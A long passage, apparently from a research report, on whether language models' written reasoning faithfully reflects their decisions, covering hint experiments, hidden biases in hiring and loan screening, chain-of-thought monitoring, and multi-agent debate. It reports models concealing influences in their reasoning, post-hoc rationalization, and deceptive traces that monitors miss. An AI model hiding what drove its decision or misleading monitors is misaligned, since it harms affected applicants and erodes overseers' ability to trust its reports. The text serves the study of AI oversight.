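The same experiments also provide plenty of evidence that written reasoning can affect a model's answer. Reasoning helped most on the logic questions, where Cox and colleagues' probe was weakest, and raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65 to 90 percent. Scalena and colleagues kept only problems on which the model failed without reasoning, so the text before the boundary made a large difference in every case they analyzed. In many of those runs, the model had high confidence in one answer partway through and later switched to another. The runs with a switch were about twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer.

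Experiments that insert errors into the reasoning point to the same conclusion. Jia and Mu found that corrupted steps changed more answers on harder material, and they found a similar range within a single test. Across 29 subjects with the same format and the same kinds of planted error, the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5 percent in high-school psychology to 53.7 percent in a subject called global facts. A second model, from Meta's Llama family, showed the same overall pattern. Errors planted early in the reasoning did more harm than errors planted late.

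The global facts result complicates the idea that hard problems need written steps. Those questions test knowledge, and a model that lacks it may accept whatever claim the researchers plant. The text then affects the answer, but this looks more like suggestibility than careful calculation. Planted number errors had an even larger effect on the multistep arithmetic problems, which are better evidence that a model calculates with what it has written.

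Training also affects how often a model follows planted errors. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed far fewer of them, between 2.7 and 16.8 percent depending on the material. Jia and Mu think such models learn to check their own steps, so the low rates need not mean that the models ignore their written reasoning.

Backtracking is another sign that a model is still working out its answer. Boppana and colleagues looked for moments when DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, reversed course or wrote that it had just realized something. On the easier questions, these moments made up 4.5 percent of steps in ordinary responses, but 2 percent in responses where the probe's confidence started at 90 percent or more and never fell below that. In one run, the model was using Python 2 syntax to answer a question about Python 3, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90 percent. At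 step 38 the model began to discuss the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction changed to the correct answer at about the same time.

So backtracking tends to mark a genuine change, but the link is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says that such moments appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts, yet confident responses still contained them at nearly half the usual rate. The timing was also inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift in the probe on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, while in GPT-OSS they tended to come before it. The words "wait, let me reconsider" are some evidence that the answer was open, but a reader can't tell whether they led to the change or came after it.

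Li and colleagues found that the settings where reasoning improved accuracy most tended to have the worst match between internal commitment and text. This seems to contradict the other findings, but both can be true, because a model can solve a hard problem in its first few steps and then write many more. In that case, the text caused the answer but is misleading about when the answer formed.

### The last line

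Error-insertion tests can mislead when the reasoning ends by stating the answer. Worked solutions to school mathematics problems usually do this, with a line such as "The answer is 24." In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave such solutions to a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, with errors inserted into one third of the solution at a time. Errors in the first or middle third did no harm, but errors in the last third cut accuracy from 97 to 21 percent. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept all the reasoning, errors in the last third cut accuracy only from 96 to 92 percent. The first test had therefore mostly measured whether the model copied the answer line, not whether the important calculation happens at the end.

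The copying can override correct reasoning. When Garcia attached a wrong answer line to correct steps, the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) fell from 99 percent to zero. Larger models followed the wrong line less often, 30 percent of the time with 14 billion parameters and only 1 percent with 32 billion. When the steps were wrong and the answer line was correct, the smallest model still got 95 percent right.

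A correct answer line can therefore hide the effect of an error in the steps, and a corrupted one can make the last steps look more important than they are. Corrupted answer lines may also explain some of the answers that changed when Scalena and colleagues altered numbers after the boundary, because text near the end often restates the answer. Jia and Mu cut off everything after the planted error, so no later answer line could hide its effect. Some of their errors openly asserted a wrong answer, but errors that did not, such as false analogies, had broadly similar effects.

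The auditor who reverses a bank's loan assessments faces this problem too. If the rewritten paragraph ends with "so the bank should approve this application," and the verdict changes, the model may have copied that sentence and ignored the reasons above it. Running the test again without that sentence would show whether the reasons alone change the verdict.

Garcia recommends that researchers running such tests check how often the model can answer from the question alone, record where the text states the answer, and corrupt every part of the reasoning instead of one chosen part. Garcia also tested models while they were writing their own solutions and found early commitment in fewer than 5 percent of cases. A model that copies the last line of a finished solution may still depend on the steps when it writes them itself.

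### What a probe can and cannot prove

A probe that predicts a model's answer before the reasoning starts shows that the answer is predictable from how the model has processed the question, but does not prove that the model has already decided. Similarly, someone who knows that a bank always refuses bankrupt applicants can predict a refusal before the loan officer has opened the file or decided anything. When Cox and colleagues checked which words their probe directions corresponded to, they found general ideas such as "impossible" more often than the answers themselves. The model may have formed only an impression that usually leads to a certain answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It measures when a model's preference among possible answers becomes stable, but does not take this to show whether the stated reasons are faithful.

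A probe's results also depend on how researchers train and question it. Jia and Mu trained one to recognize whether a model had ignored, corrected or followed a planted error. It scored 99.9 percent with labels from a crude keyword rule and 75 percent with better labels, because the rule had made the task artificially easy. Jo used a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. When asked what answer the other model was going to give, it identified "walk" in 2 of 16 runs, even when the activations included the answer itself. When asked whether the other model would say walk or drive, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16.

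Steering can supply the causal evidence that a probe lacks, but Esakkiraja and colleagues, like Cox and colleagues, kept steering throughout the reasoning and while the model wrote its answer. Their results show that the direction can influence the outcome, but they don't isolate a decision made before the reasoning began. On When2Call, steering flipped 62 percent of Qwen3-4B's choices toward using a tool when the model reasoned, compared with 29 percent when it answered directly. Steering may have worked partly by changing what the model wrote, or the longer text may just have given it more time to take effect.

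In other experiments, researchers could read a model's internal state but hardly change it. Cox and colleagues had little success steering the one reasoning model they tried. Jia and Mu pushed a model's activations along a single direction in 11,556 runs without changing how it handled planted errors. A stronger method that used eight directions changed the model's behavior in only 14 of the 57 cases where it had followed the error. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal features active when a model answered directly with those active when it answered after reasoning. A large overlap barely predicted whether removing the shared features would lower the probability of the answer.

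Checking whether a model's answer is correct cannot replace these tests. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, found only weak or inconsistent links between correctness and their measure of unfaithful reasoning.

A good probe can still show that a model's written reasoning is misleading. The DeepSeek-R1 probe was well calibrated, so when it gave an answer 90 percent confidence, it was right about nine times in ten. If the probe assigns high confidence to an answer, early answering produces the same answer at that point, and the model writes that it has no idea yet, then the written reasoning misrepresents how settled the decision is. This does not show whether different reasoning would have changed the decision.

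### Which kind are public decisions?

These experiments used exam questions, puzzles and software tools, so any comparison with a government office, which deals with benefit claims, permits and complaints, is a judgment by analogy.

Many official decisions are quick classifications of a short file, such as whether a message is abusive or whether an application falls within a program's scope. Of the tasks Cox and colleagues tested, the questions about socially acceptable behavior are the most similar to these decisions. In all five models, the probe predicted the answers to those questions almost perfectly before any reasoning, and adding the reasoning changed accuracy by less than three percentage points. For decisions like these, the model would probably have given the same verdict in most cases without written reasoning.

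Other decisions, such as working out a pension, are more like the harder problems. A model might have to count years of contributions, subtract a gap, apply a reduced rate to part of the period and check the total against a minimum. Because each step needs a number from the one before, the written steps are much more likely to affect the decision, and a claimant who finds a mistake in them has probably found a mistake in the decision.

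Most offices handle both easy and hard decisions, and the same type of decision can be easy in one case and hard in the next. If larger models can settle more questions before they reason, as the results on the DeepSeek family suggest, then after an upgrade, reasoning that used to produce the decision could merely accompany it, with no visible change in the letters people receive.

An office that uses a closed commercial model cannot probe its activations, and it cannot edit the raw reasoning if the developer hides it. If the product allows it, the office can still run a sample of old files with and without written reasoning and compare the verdicts. If the verdicts match, the model did not need the written reasoning to reach them. To learn whether contrary reasoning would have changed those verdicts, the office would need a model whose reasoning it can edit.

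## Explanations that omit what moved the model

A model's written reasoning can influence a decision and still omit the factor that changed the outcome. Suppose a bank's model is slightly more likely to refuse a loan to someone from a certain postcode, and before refusing one such applicant it writes a paragraph saying that their debts are too high. If an auditor reversed that paragraph, the decision might well change, so the paragraph would count as a decision input. But the model would have called the same debts manageable if the applicant had lived in a different postcode, and the applicant can't learn that from the paragraph.

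To catch this, the auditor has to change only the postcode, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the reasoning mentions the postcode. Researchers have run such tests on language models since 2023, often by planting a hint in an exam question.

### The hint experiment

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to the skeptical blog post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, they built sets of similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature, which affected the models' answers but appeared in none of the chains of thought. One such feature was a pattern in where the right answer appeared in the worked examples before the question.

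Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a later version on 12 open models. It has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, and the researcher records its answer and its reasoning.
2. The model gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. The hint counts as influential only if the model changes its answer and picks the hinted option.
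4. For those cases alone, another language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

disclosure rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

*CRoS* (2026) uses wrong hints in its own version, and only on questions that the model gets right without a hint, because if the model then switches to the hinted answer, the hint is a more likely cause than the model's own errors.

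The best-known results come from Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, who tested two reasoning models in 2025. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news report on the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where the model appeared to rely on it, compared with 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

Young's models disclosed more, 69.7 percent of the time on average over 10,276 influenced answers, but they ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The kind of hint also mattered:

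| What the hint said | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

The two hints at the top, which the models disclosed least, also most resemble the contents of an official file. A benefits file may well include the previous decision on the same claim and a senior colleague's opinion.

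### How much depends on the scorer

Young's result for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues reported for the same model. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed between the studies. The scoring also differed, which alone can change the result. When Young scored the same influenced answers with three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

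*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes a 2026 project that repeated the test on 30 models, using an automated research system built at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. With a recent Claude model as the scorer, DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was far higher than Chen and colleagues had found, but it was close to their result with a Claude model from the period of the original study.

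Scorers can disagree about whether a hint changed a model's answer. In one disputed transcript, DeepSeek-R1 reached option B on a contract-law question by applying the relevant rule, and noted that the hint in the attached data also gave B, "so that confirms." The older scorer classified the answer as relying on the hint, while the newer one classified it as an answer the model would have reached anyway. The transcript alone can't settle which scorer was right, so it makes more sense to compare rates within one study than to treat any single rate as a fact about a model.

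All 30 models in the Redwood project followed wrong hints, including those released in 2026. Among the Claude models, Fable 5 followed them most often. OpenAI's GPT-5 disclosed hints fairly well, but the newer GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely mentioned them.

Every model also disclosed less when the hint was correct, by a median of 34 points. Part of this gap arose because models sometimes find the right answer on a second try without help, but after the project dropped questions where that happened, the gap was still 19 points. A likely reason is that a model can build a sound argument for a correct answer without mentioning the hint. If so, tests with wrong hints may overstate how much models disclose when either decision is defensible, as is often the case when an employer chooses whom to interview.

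### Resumes that differ only in the name

Hiring is the clearest practical case. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models resumes from the information technology sector and asked them to decide whether to offer each candidate an interview. They changed only the name on a resume, to signal a Black or a White candidate, or a man or a woman. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings, and the results are averages over all four.

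The instructions worked with a bare prompt, and interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than two percentage points in the open models. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta's page, the gap in one open model, Mistral Small, grew from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models that answered only yes or no, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

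When the commercial models had to write brief reasoning before deciding, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. The written reasoning may have helped close the gap in the first condition, but an employer could not have predicted when it would stop helping.

All the gaps favored Black candidates over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's page caused the gaps, but similar gaps remained after they removed it.

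They then searched the models' written reasons for race and gender in the conditions where the gaps were statistically significant, using keywords and a review by GPT-4o, and found no mention of either. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its trained reasoning switched on, in a scenario where its interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and female candidates. Changing the name flipped the decision on 63 resumes, and the reasoning did not acknowledge race or gender in any of those cases.

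Some of the 63 flips may have happened by chance, but random flips would go in each direction about equally often, so they can't account for a gap of 10 points.

Further evidence that race itself moved the decisions comes from inside the open models. Karvonen and Marks compared average activations on prompts about Black and White people, which gave them a direction u, and located the midpoint b between the two groups along it. While the model screened resumes, they moved every activation v to that midpoint:

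v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the activation lies along the direction. They did the same for gender. The edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below one. It also shrank the gap on anonymized resumes that listed a historically Black college such as Howard or Morehouse, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

The screening task was simpler than real hiring. The prompts usually had no detailed job description, and the study covered only two racial groups and two genders.

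### Instructions to stick to the merits

The anti-discrimination instructions may be part of why the explanations did not mention race. Karvonen and Marks did not test this, but a later experiment on other decisions makes it plausible.

In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) gave seven reasoning models everyday choices, such as which flight to book. They added a passing remark, for example that one airline had drawn criticism for its labor practices. The remarks changed 31 to 53 percent of choices, depending on the model. Another language model, used as a monitor and told exactly which remark to look for, found the remark's influence in the reasoning for only 16 percent of the changed choices.

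The researchers then added an instruction that a developer might sensibly use, telling the model to base its analysis on practical factors such as price and timing. The remarks changed choices almost as often as before, but the monitor now detected their influence in only 5 percent of the changed cases. Similarly, an employer who tells a model to consider only qualifications may get explanations that look more impartial while the same influences still affect the model's choices.

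### Searching for factors nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks knew which factors to test. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for factors. A language model reads a sample of applications and proposes factors that might sway a decision. For each factor, the system writes two versions of an application, one with the factor and one without, and records the decision of the model being tested on each. If the factor has no effect, adding it should flip roughly as many decisions toward approval as toward rejection. A factor counts as an unmentioned bias if the flips are clearly unbalanced and the tested model cites the factor in at most 30 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

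Here "bias" means only a systematic shift in decisions. It may or may not be unfair.

Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), the system found the same pro-female and pro-minority shifts in most models, usually of 2 to 6 points. It also found shifts nobody had been looking for. One model favored job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. Two models favored loan applications written in a formal tone.

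Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing a high debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, citing good credit that outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. As in the postcode example at the start of the section, the debt ratio may have figured in both decisions, but religion affected how the model weighed it.

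Models differ widely in what they mention. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related factor in 6 percent of ordinary responses, while xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5 percent. But Grok often mentioned such factors only to dismiss them, for example by calling an applicant's background irrelevant to the finances. Such a dismissal doesn't show that the factor had no influence.

Arcuschin and colleagues checked the method by giving one model secret biases through its instructions, and the method detected 34 of 40. Its main weakness is that it can test only factors generated by a language model. It may also identify the wrong factor if rewriting an application changes more than intended, and the researchers discarded 42 percent of the proposed factors for that reason.

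### Influences that take work to use

A first name or a professor's opinion can sway a model without any reasoning. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that this makes hint experiments a poor guide to more serious cases. The paper treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for tasks too long to do without written steps, rather than as an account of how the model reached its answer. A model can copy a hinted answer without a scratchpad, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear there. If the model has to work something out before it can use a clue, that work should appear in the chain of thought.

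METR tested this by giving models clues to questions they otherwise couldn't answer. According to its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice the clue's use.

In *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families. The models often followed simple hints without acknowledging them, but when using the hint required a calculation, they did so barely more often than the baseline. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the answer should be A and then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." A monitor could catch this post-hoc rationalization because it is visible in the trace.

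Duzan and Cooper Stickland found a smaller improvement. They replaced the remark about the airline with a chain of facts scattered through the prompt: one company licensed the airline, another handled its baggage, and the second had paid a fine for withholding overtime pay. The monitor detected the influence in 51 percent of changed choices, up from 12 percent for the same remarks in simple form. Stronger models needed longer chains before they had to write the steps down. Six links were enough for most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15. As models improve, they may therefore be influenced in more ways without having to write the steps down.

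*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports cases where a model demonstrably needed its written reasoning to reach the answer, yet the text didn't reveal what the monitor was looking for. This can easily happen because a model may need written steps to compare two long careers but none to notice a candidate's name.

Zaman and Srivastava object that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, and some evidence supports them. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that fail the hint test pass other tests of faithfulness.

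METR's results offer some reassurance to an engineer who worries that a model will plan an elaborate fraud, because such a plan takes many steps. They don't reassure a rejected job candidate who may have been judged on race or gender, because those are simple cues. Learning that the stated reasons were accurate but incomplete doesn't help the candidate either, if the missing reason would have supported a complaint.

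### Summaries in place of traces

Most people never see a model's full chain of thought. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI give customers of their main models at most a summary, which can omit the deciding factor even when the chain of thought includes it. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) compared full chains of thought with these summaries and found the full versions more detailed.

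Summaries also make the newest models hard to test. The Redwood project had to score all the GPT and Gemini models, and the latest Claude models, from summaries of their reasoning. The decline in disclosure from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 could therefore reflect a change in how the models reason or in how OpenAI summarizes their reasoning, and outsiders can't tell which. Duzan and Cooper Stickland had only summaries for the Claude models, but they point out that any company monitoring those models would too.

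When the hint influenced the open models Young tested, a keyword search found it in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning traces but in only 28.6 percent of the answers shown to users. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its traces and in none of its answers. Young takes this as a sign that models systematically suppress the admission that they used the hint. The evidence doesn't establish that, because an answer is usually much shorter than a trace and has to leave most things out. Whatever the cause, people who read only the answer usually aren't told about the hint.

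### Traces as evidence of safety

Developers publish a safety report, often called a system card, with each major model. If the report cites a reading of the model's chain of thought, readers need to know how often such a reading misses something. In its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no viable test devoted to the faithfulness of reasoning. It explained that the hint test depended on subtle misbehavior it no longer regularly saw in recent models.

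The Redwood project found that this explanation was mistaken, and its write-up credits Fabien Roger, an Anthropic researcher, with spotting the error. Sonnet 4.5 still followed wrong hints. For example, after seeing examples in which a small black square marked the right answer, it chose the option with the square on 24 percent of eligible questions. The test therefore still worked, and Anthropic could have used it to estimate how much people would miss by reading the traces.

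When someone reads a model's reasoning to predict what it will do, a prediction of deception is much more reliable than a prediction of honesty. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), Gemma 27B, a small Google model, reasoned about whether to be honest or to deceive, then made a recommendation. Another model read the reasoning, cut off before it revealed the decision, and predicted the outcome. It identified about 97 percent of the traces that ended in honesty but only 53 percent of those that ended in deception, which is close to chance.

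Applied to 100 traces of each kind, those rates give the following:

| Prediction | Ended in honesty | Ended in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 97 | 47 |
| Deceptive | 3 | 53 |

The reader was right in 53 of its 56 predictions of deception, but wrong in 47 of its 144 predictions of honesty, or about a third. Deception should be much rarer in real use than in this even mix, so a larger share of the deception predictions would be wrong and a smaller share of the honesty predictions would be. The reader would still miss nearly half of the deceptive cases.

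Reading the trace may also add little to reading the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with questions such as how to vote on resettling refugees and signs of the user's political leanings. For all 15, the trace less often recorded a decision to tailor the answer when those signs came from a software tool, such as an email search, than when the same text was in the user's message. Two monitors then looked for tailored answers with and without the trace. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, the trace improved their scores by less than 0.03.

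If a trace contains an explicit plan to cheat, an overseer has good reason to investigate. A trace with nothing suspicious in it is some evidence against influences that take many written steps to use, but very little evidence against simple ones. To rule out a simple influence, someone has to change it and run the model again. Unlike experiments that edit a model's reasoning or activations, this test works even with a closed commercial model, because it requires only two versions of the same file.

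## Debates and panels of AI models

In some systems, several models answer a question, criticize each other's answers and revise their own. The models usually answer once before they read anything from each other, so anyone who keeps those first answers can compare them with the final decision. This makes it easier to check whether the arguments led to the result than it is with a single chain of thought.

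### How a debate runs

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe the standard design, which has four steps:

1. Several agents, which may be copies of one model or different models, answer the question independently.
2. Each agent reads the other agents' answers and reasoning.
3. Each agent answers again. Steps 2 and 3 may repeat for several rounds.
4. The answer that most agents give becomes the decision.

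Some commercial products use parts of this design. Microsoft's research assistant, Researcher, has a feature called Council, which gives the same task to a model from Anthropic and a model from OpenAI. According to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), by gauravanand on Microsoft's blog, each model writes a full report, and a judge model summarizes where the two agree and differ. The user can read both reports, but the models never respond to each other, so Council is a panel without a debate. In a second feature, Critique, one model drafts a report and another reviews and improves it. On 100 research tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the grader, reviewed reports scored 2.58 points higher on factual accuracy than reports by a single model, which is some evidence that the review affects the reports users receive.

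xAI sells a version of Grok that runs 4 or 16 agents at once. Its documentation page, xAI's *Multi Agent*, says that the agents "discuss and collaborate" and that a leader agent then writes the answer. Users see the leader's answer and its tool calls, such as web searches, but not the other agents' reasoning. They know that a discussion took place, but they can't read it.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a free program called LLM Council. In his description, quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*, several models answer a question, then review and rank each other's work, and a "Chairman" model writes the final response. In both Karpathy's program and xAI's product, one model produces the final answer, which may differ from the majority view among the others.

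### What a vote does without any debate

Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right in 0.6³ = 21.6 percent of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2 percent, so the majority is right 64.8 percent of the time. With five agents, the figure is 68.3 percent. All of this gain comes from counting votes, because the agents have not communicated.

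Majority voting improves accuracy only if the agents make different mistakes. If three agents are each right 60 percent of the time, but are always right or wrong together, the majority is also right 60 percent of the time. Adding more agents that make the same mistakes doesn't change this.

Choi and colleagues measured how much debate adds to voting. They gave seven sets of test questions to groups of five agents, all copies of the same small model, and compared a vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after debate. In the version of debate shown here, each agent read all the others' answers.

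| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote before any debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Vote after five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

It is safer to conclude from the table that debate added little to the vote than that it generally makes answers worse. Much of Qwen's drop in accuracy after debate comes from a single set of arithmetic problems, on which the first vote was right 99 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent after two rounds of debate. Without the arithmetic, Qwen's averages are almost equal, at 73.2 percent for the first vote and 73.4 percent after two rounds, while Llama's first vote still leads by about 2.5 points. On school mathematics, a larger Qwen model scored about the same with a vote (94.3 percent) as with debate (94.0 percent), far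 above the 75.7 percent of a single agent.

### Why talking can add nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain this result with a theorem about martingales, which are quantities whose expected next value equals their present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example, because each bet may win or lose but on average leaves the gambler with the same amount. The theorem states conditions under which an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale.

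In the model, each agent holds a weight α for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. When the agent reads the group's answers, it adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it. Here p(i, t) is the probability that agent i puts on the correct answer after round t, and N(i) is the set of agents whose answers agent i reads, including itself.

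If the average of p(j, t−1) over all j in N(i) equals p(i, t−1), then

E[p(i, t) | all weights after round t−1] = p(i, t−1)

If an agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it reads, a round of debate does not change its expected belief. This condition holds when all the agents are copies of one model and every agent reads all the others.

Suppose three copies of a model each start with a weight of 6 on the correct answer and 4 on the wrong one, so each is right 60 percent of the time. Each copy then reads all three answers, of which 1.8 are correct on average, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time it appears. Its expected new belief in the correct answer is (6 + 1.8) / (10 + 3) = 7.8 / 13, which is still 60 percent. The belief rises to 9/13 if all three answers are correct and falls to 6/13 if all three are wrong. If the copies vote again, the majority is right 64.6 percent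 of the time, slightly less than the 64.8 percent before the debate, because they have all read the same answers and their beliefs have moved together.

The key assumption is that agents only count answers. A sound proof and a lucky guess both add 1 to the weight, so the quality of an argument has no effect. Real agents may weigh arguments, and they may also follow the majority more strongly than the model allows. A debate can then make every participant more accurate without improving the group's decision. If all three copies switch to the majority answer, each one becomes right 64.8 percent of the time instead of 60, but the group's decision is the same as in the first vote.

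### Agreement without persuasion

In experiments from September and October 2026, agreement among agents rose much more than their accuracy. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from seven companies to judge whether pieces of code were correct. The judges first voted blind, then went through three rounds in which each saw the other six verdicts with short excerpts of their reasoning. After one round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5 to 95.2 percent, while accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Of all the changes judges made to their verdicts, 96.3 percent were toward the majority they had seen.

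Shu then varied what the judges saw before deciding again:

| What each judge saw | Share of the jump in unanimity |
|---|---|
| Random verdicts with stock justifications | 69% |
| Nothing from the other judges | 79.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasoning | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts and reasoning | 100% |

Most of the agreement appeared when the judges simply looked at the code a second time, and seeing verdicts without arguments produced most of the rest. The full debate added only 4.3 percentage points of unanimity over verdicts alone.

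Before the debate, at least one judge dissented in about two-thirds of the cases that the panel got wrong, but by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Shu also tested an outside check by replacing one judge's vote with the result of some tests run on the code. Replacing one vote can change a seven-member panel's decision only when the split is 4 to 3. Before the debate, the replacement changed 8 of 2,037 decisions, all for the better, and afterward it changed none.

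These figures come from 291 of the original 600 pieces of code. Shu dropped the others because at least one judge gave a reply the software couldn't read, and the dropped cases were much more contested. The jump might look different on harder cases, although it was about as sharp when Shu removed the judge that gave most of the unreadable replies.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) compared debate among three copies of the same model with a control called reflection, in which the copies reconsidered for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's messages. Three rounds of debate raised accuracy over the first vote by 1.2 percentage points in two models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points in the third. But all three copies agreed on the same wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than after reflection.

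They also estimated how many independent voters a group was worth. If ρ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures, then

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Three agents count as three voters if their errors are unrelated, and as one if they always succeed or fail together. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, they counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflection. After debate, a unanimous answer from all three was therefore hardly better evidence than an answer from a single model.

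The two experiments differ on how often models come to agree just by reconsidering. Shu's judges mostly converged without seeing each other, but only about 36 percent of Batra and colleagues' initially divided groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of reflection, compared with 94 to 99 percent after debate. Shu's surviving cases were easier and needed only a yes-or-no verdict, which may explain much of the difference between the experiments.

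Batra and colleagues also made agents answer right after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. Among agents that went on to change their answer in a debate, 48.5 to 65.4 percent already gave the new answer at that point, depending on the model. In reflection, the range was 12.6 to 35.4 percent. In many cases, then, the agent changed its answer before it wrote its explanation for the change.

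The arguments did influence the agents that read them. In one model, another agent's reasoning shifted the probabilities about twice as much as its answer alone. Shu found that reasoning added little, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because Batra and colleagues measured shifts in probability and Shu counted unanimous verdicts. Reasoning also usually reveals which answer it supports, even without its last line. The agents responded to labels too. When the researchers relabeled another agent's message as the reading agent's own earlier response, without changing the wording, that agent moved toward it.

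When AI models debate questions of opinion, their instructions can make the same set of opinions look like a consensus or a fierce dispute. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Under friendly instructions, the models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 70.7 to 96.3 percent of replies, compared with 9.5 to 19.3 percent under hostile ones. Yet their final choices matched their initial ones in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons.

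### When debate beats the vote

The martingale result fails if agents are drawn more strongly to correct answers than to wrong ones. Choi and colleagues demonstrated this with a rule that locked in an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. With five rounds of debate, Qwen's accuracy on formal logic rose from 50 to 68 percent. Nobody can use this rule in practice, because it requires knowing the answers. When Choi and colleagues instead told agents to favor the majority answer, accuracy was higher than in ordinary debate but only about the same as in the first vote.

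More realistic methods are designed to create the same pull toward the truth. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that an agent's belief in the correct answer rises on average if agents share confidence scores that tend to be higher when their answers are right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that training can have the same effect if it teaches models to criticize messages accurately. Both proofs assume that agents have some ability to tell good answers from bad ones, an ability that the counting model leaves out.

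*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a rival theory by Hu and colleagues, which assumes that at least one initial answer fits the truth better than it fits any alternative. Under some further conditions, the other agents then recognize this correct "seed" and build on it, making debate more accurate than the first vote. Yoa and colleagues consider the two theories compatible because Hu's describes groups that have something to move them toward the truth, while the other describes groups that don't. *When Debate Helps* (2026) supports the idea of a seed with experiments in which the benefit of debate depended on how many correct proposals the agents started with.

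The theorem also assumes a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) argues that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to creative writing, where debate might improve quality. Choi and colleagues think their model can extend to open-ended tasks if similar texts count as the same answer. In their one open-ended test, on news summaries, scores barely changed from round to round.

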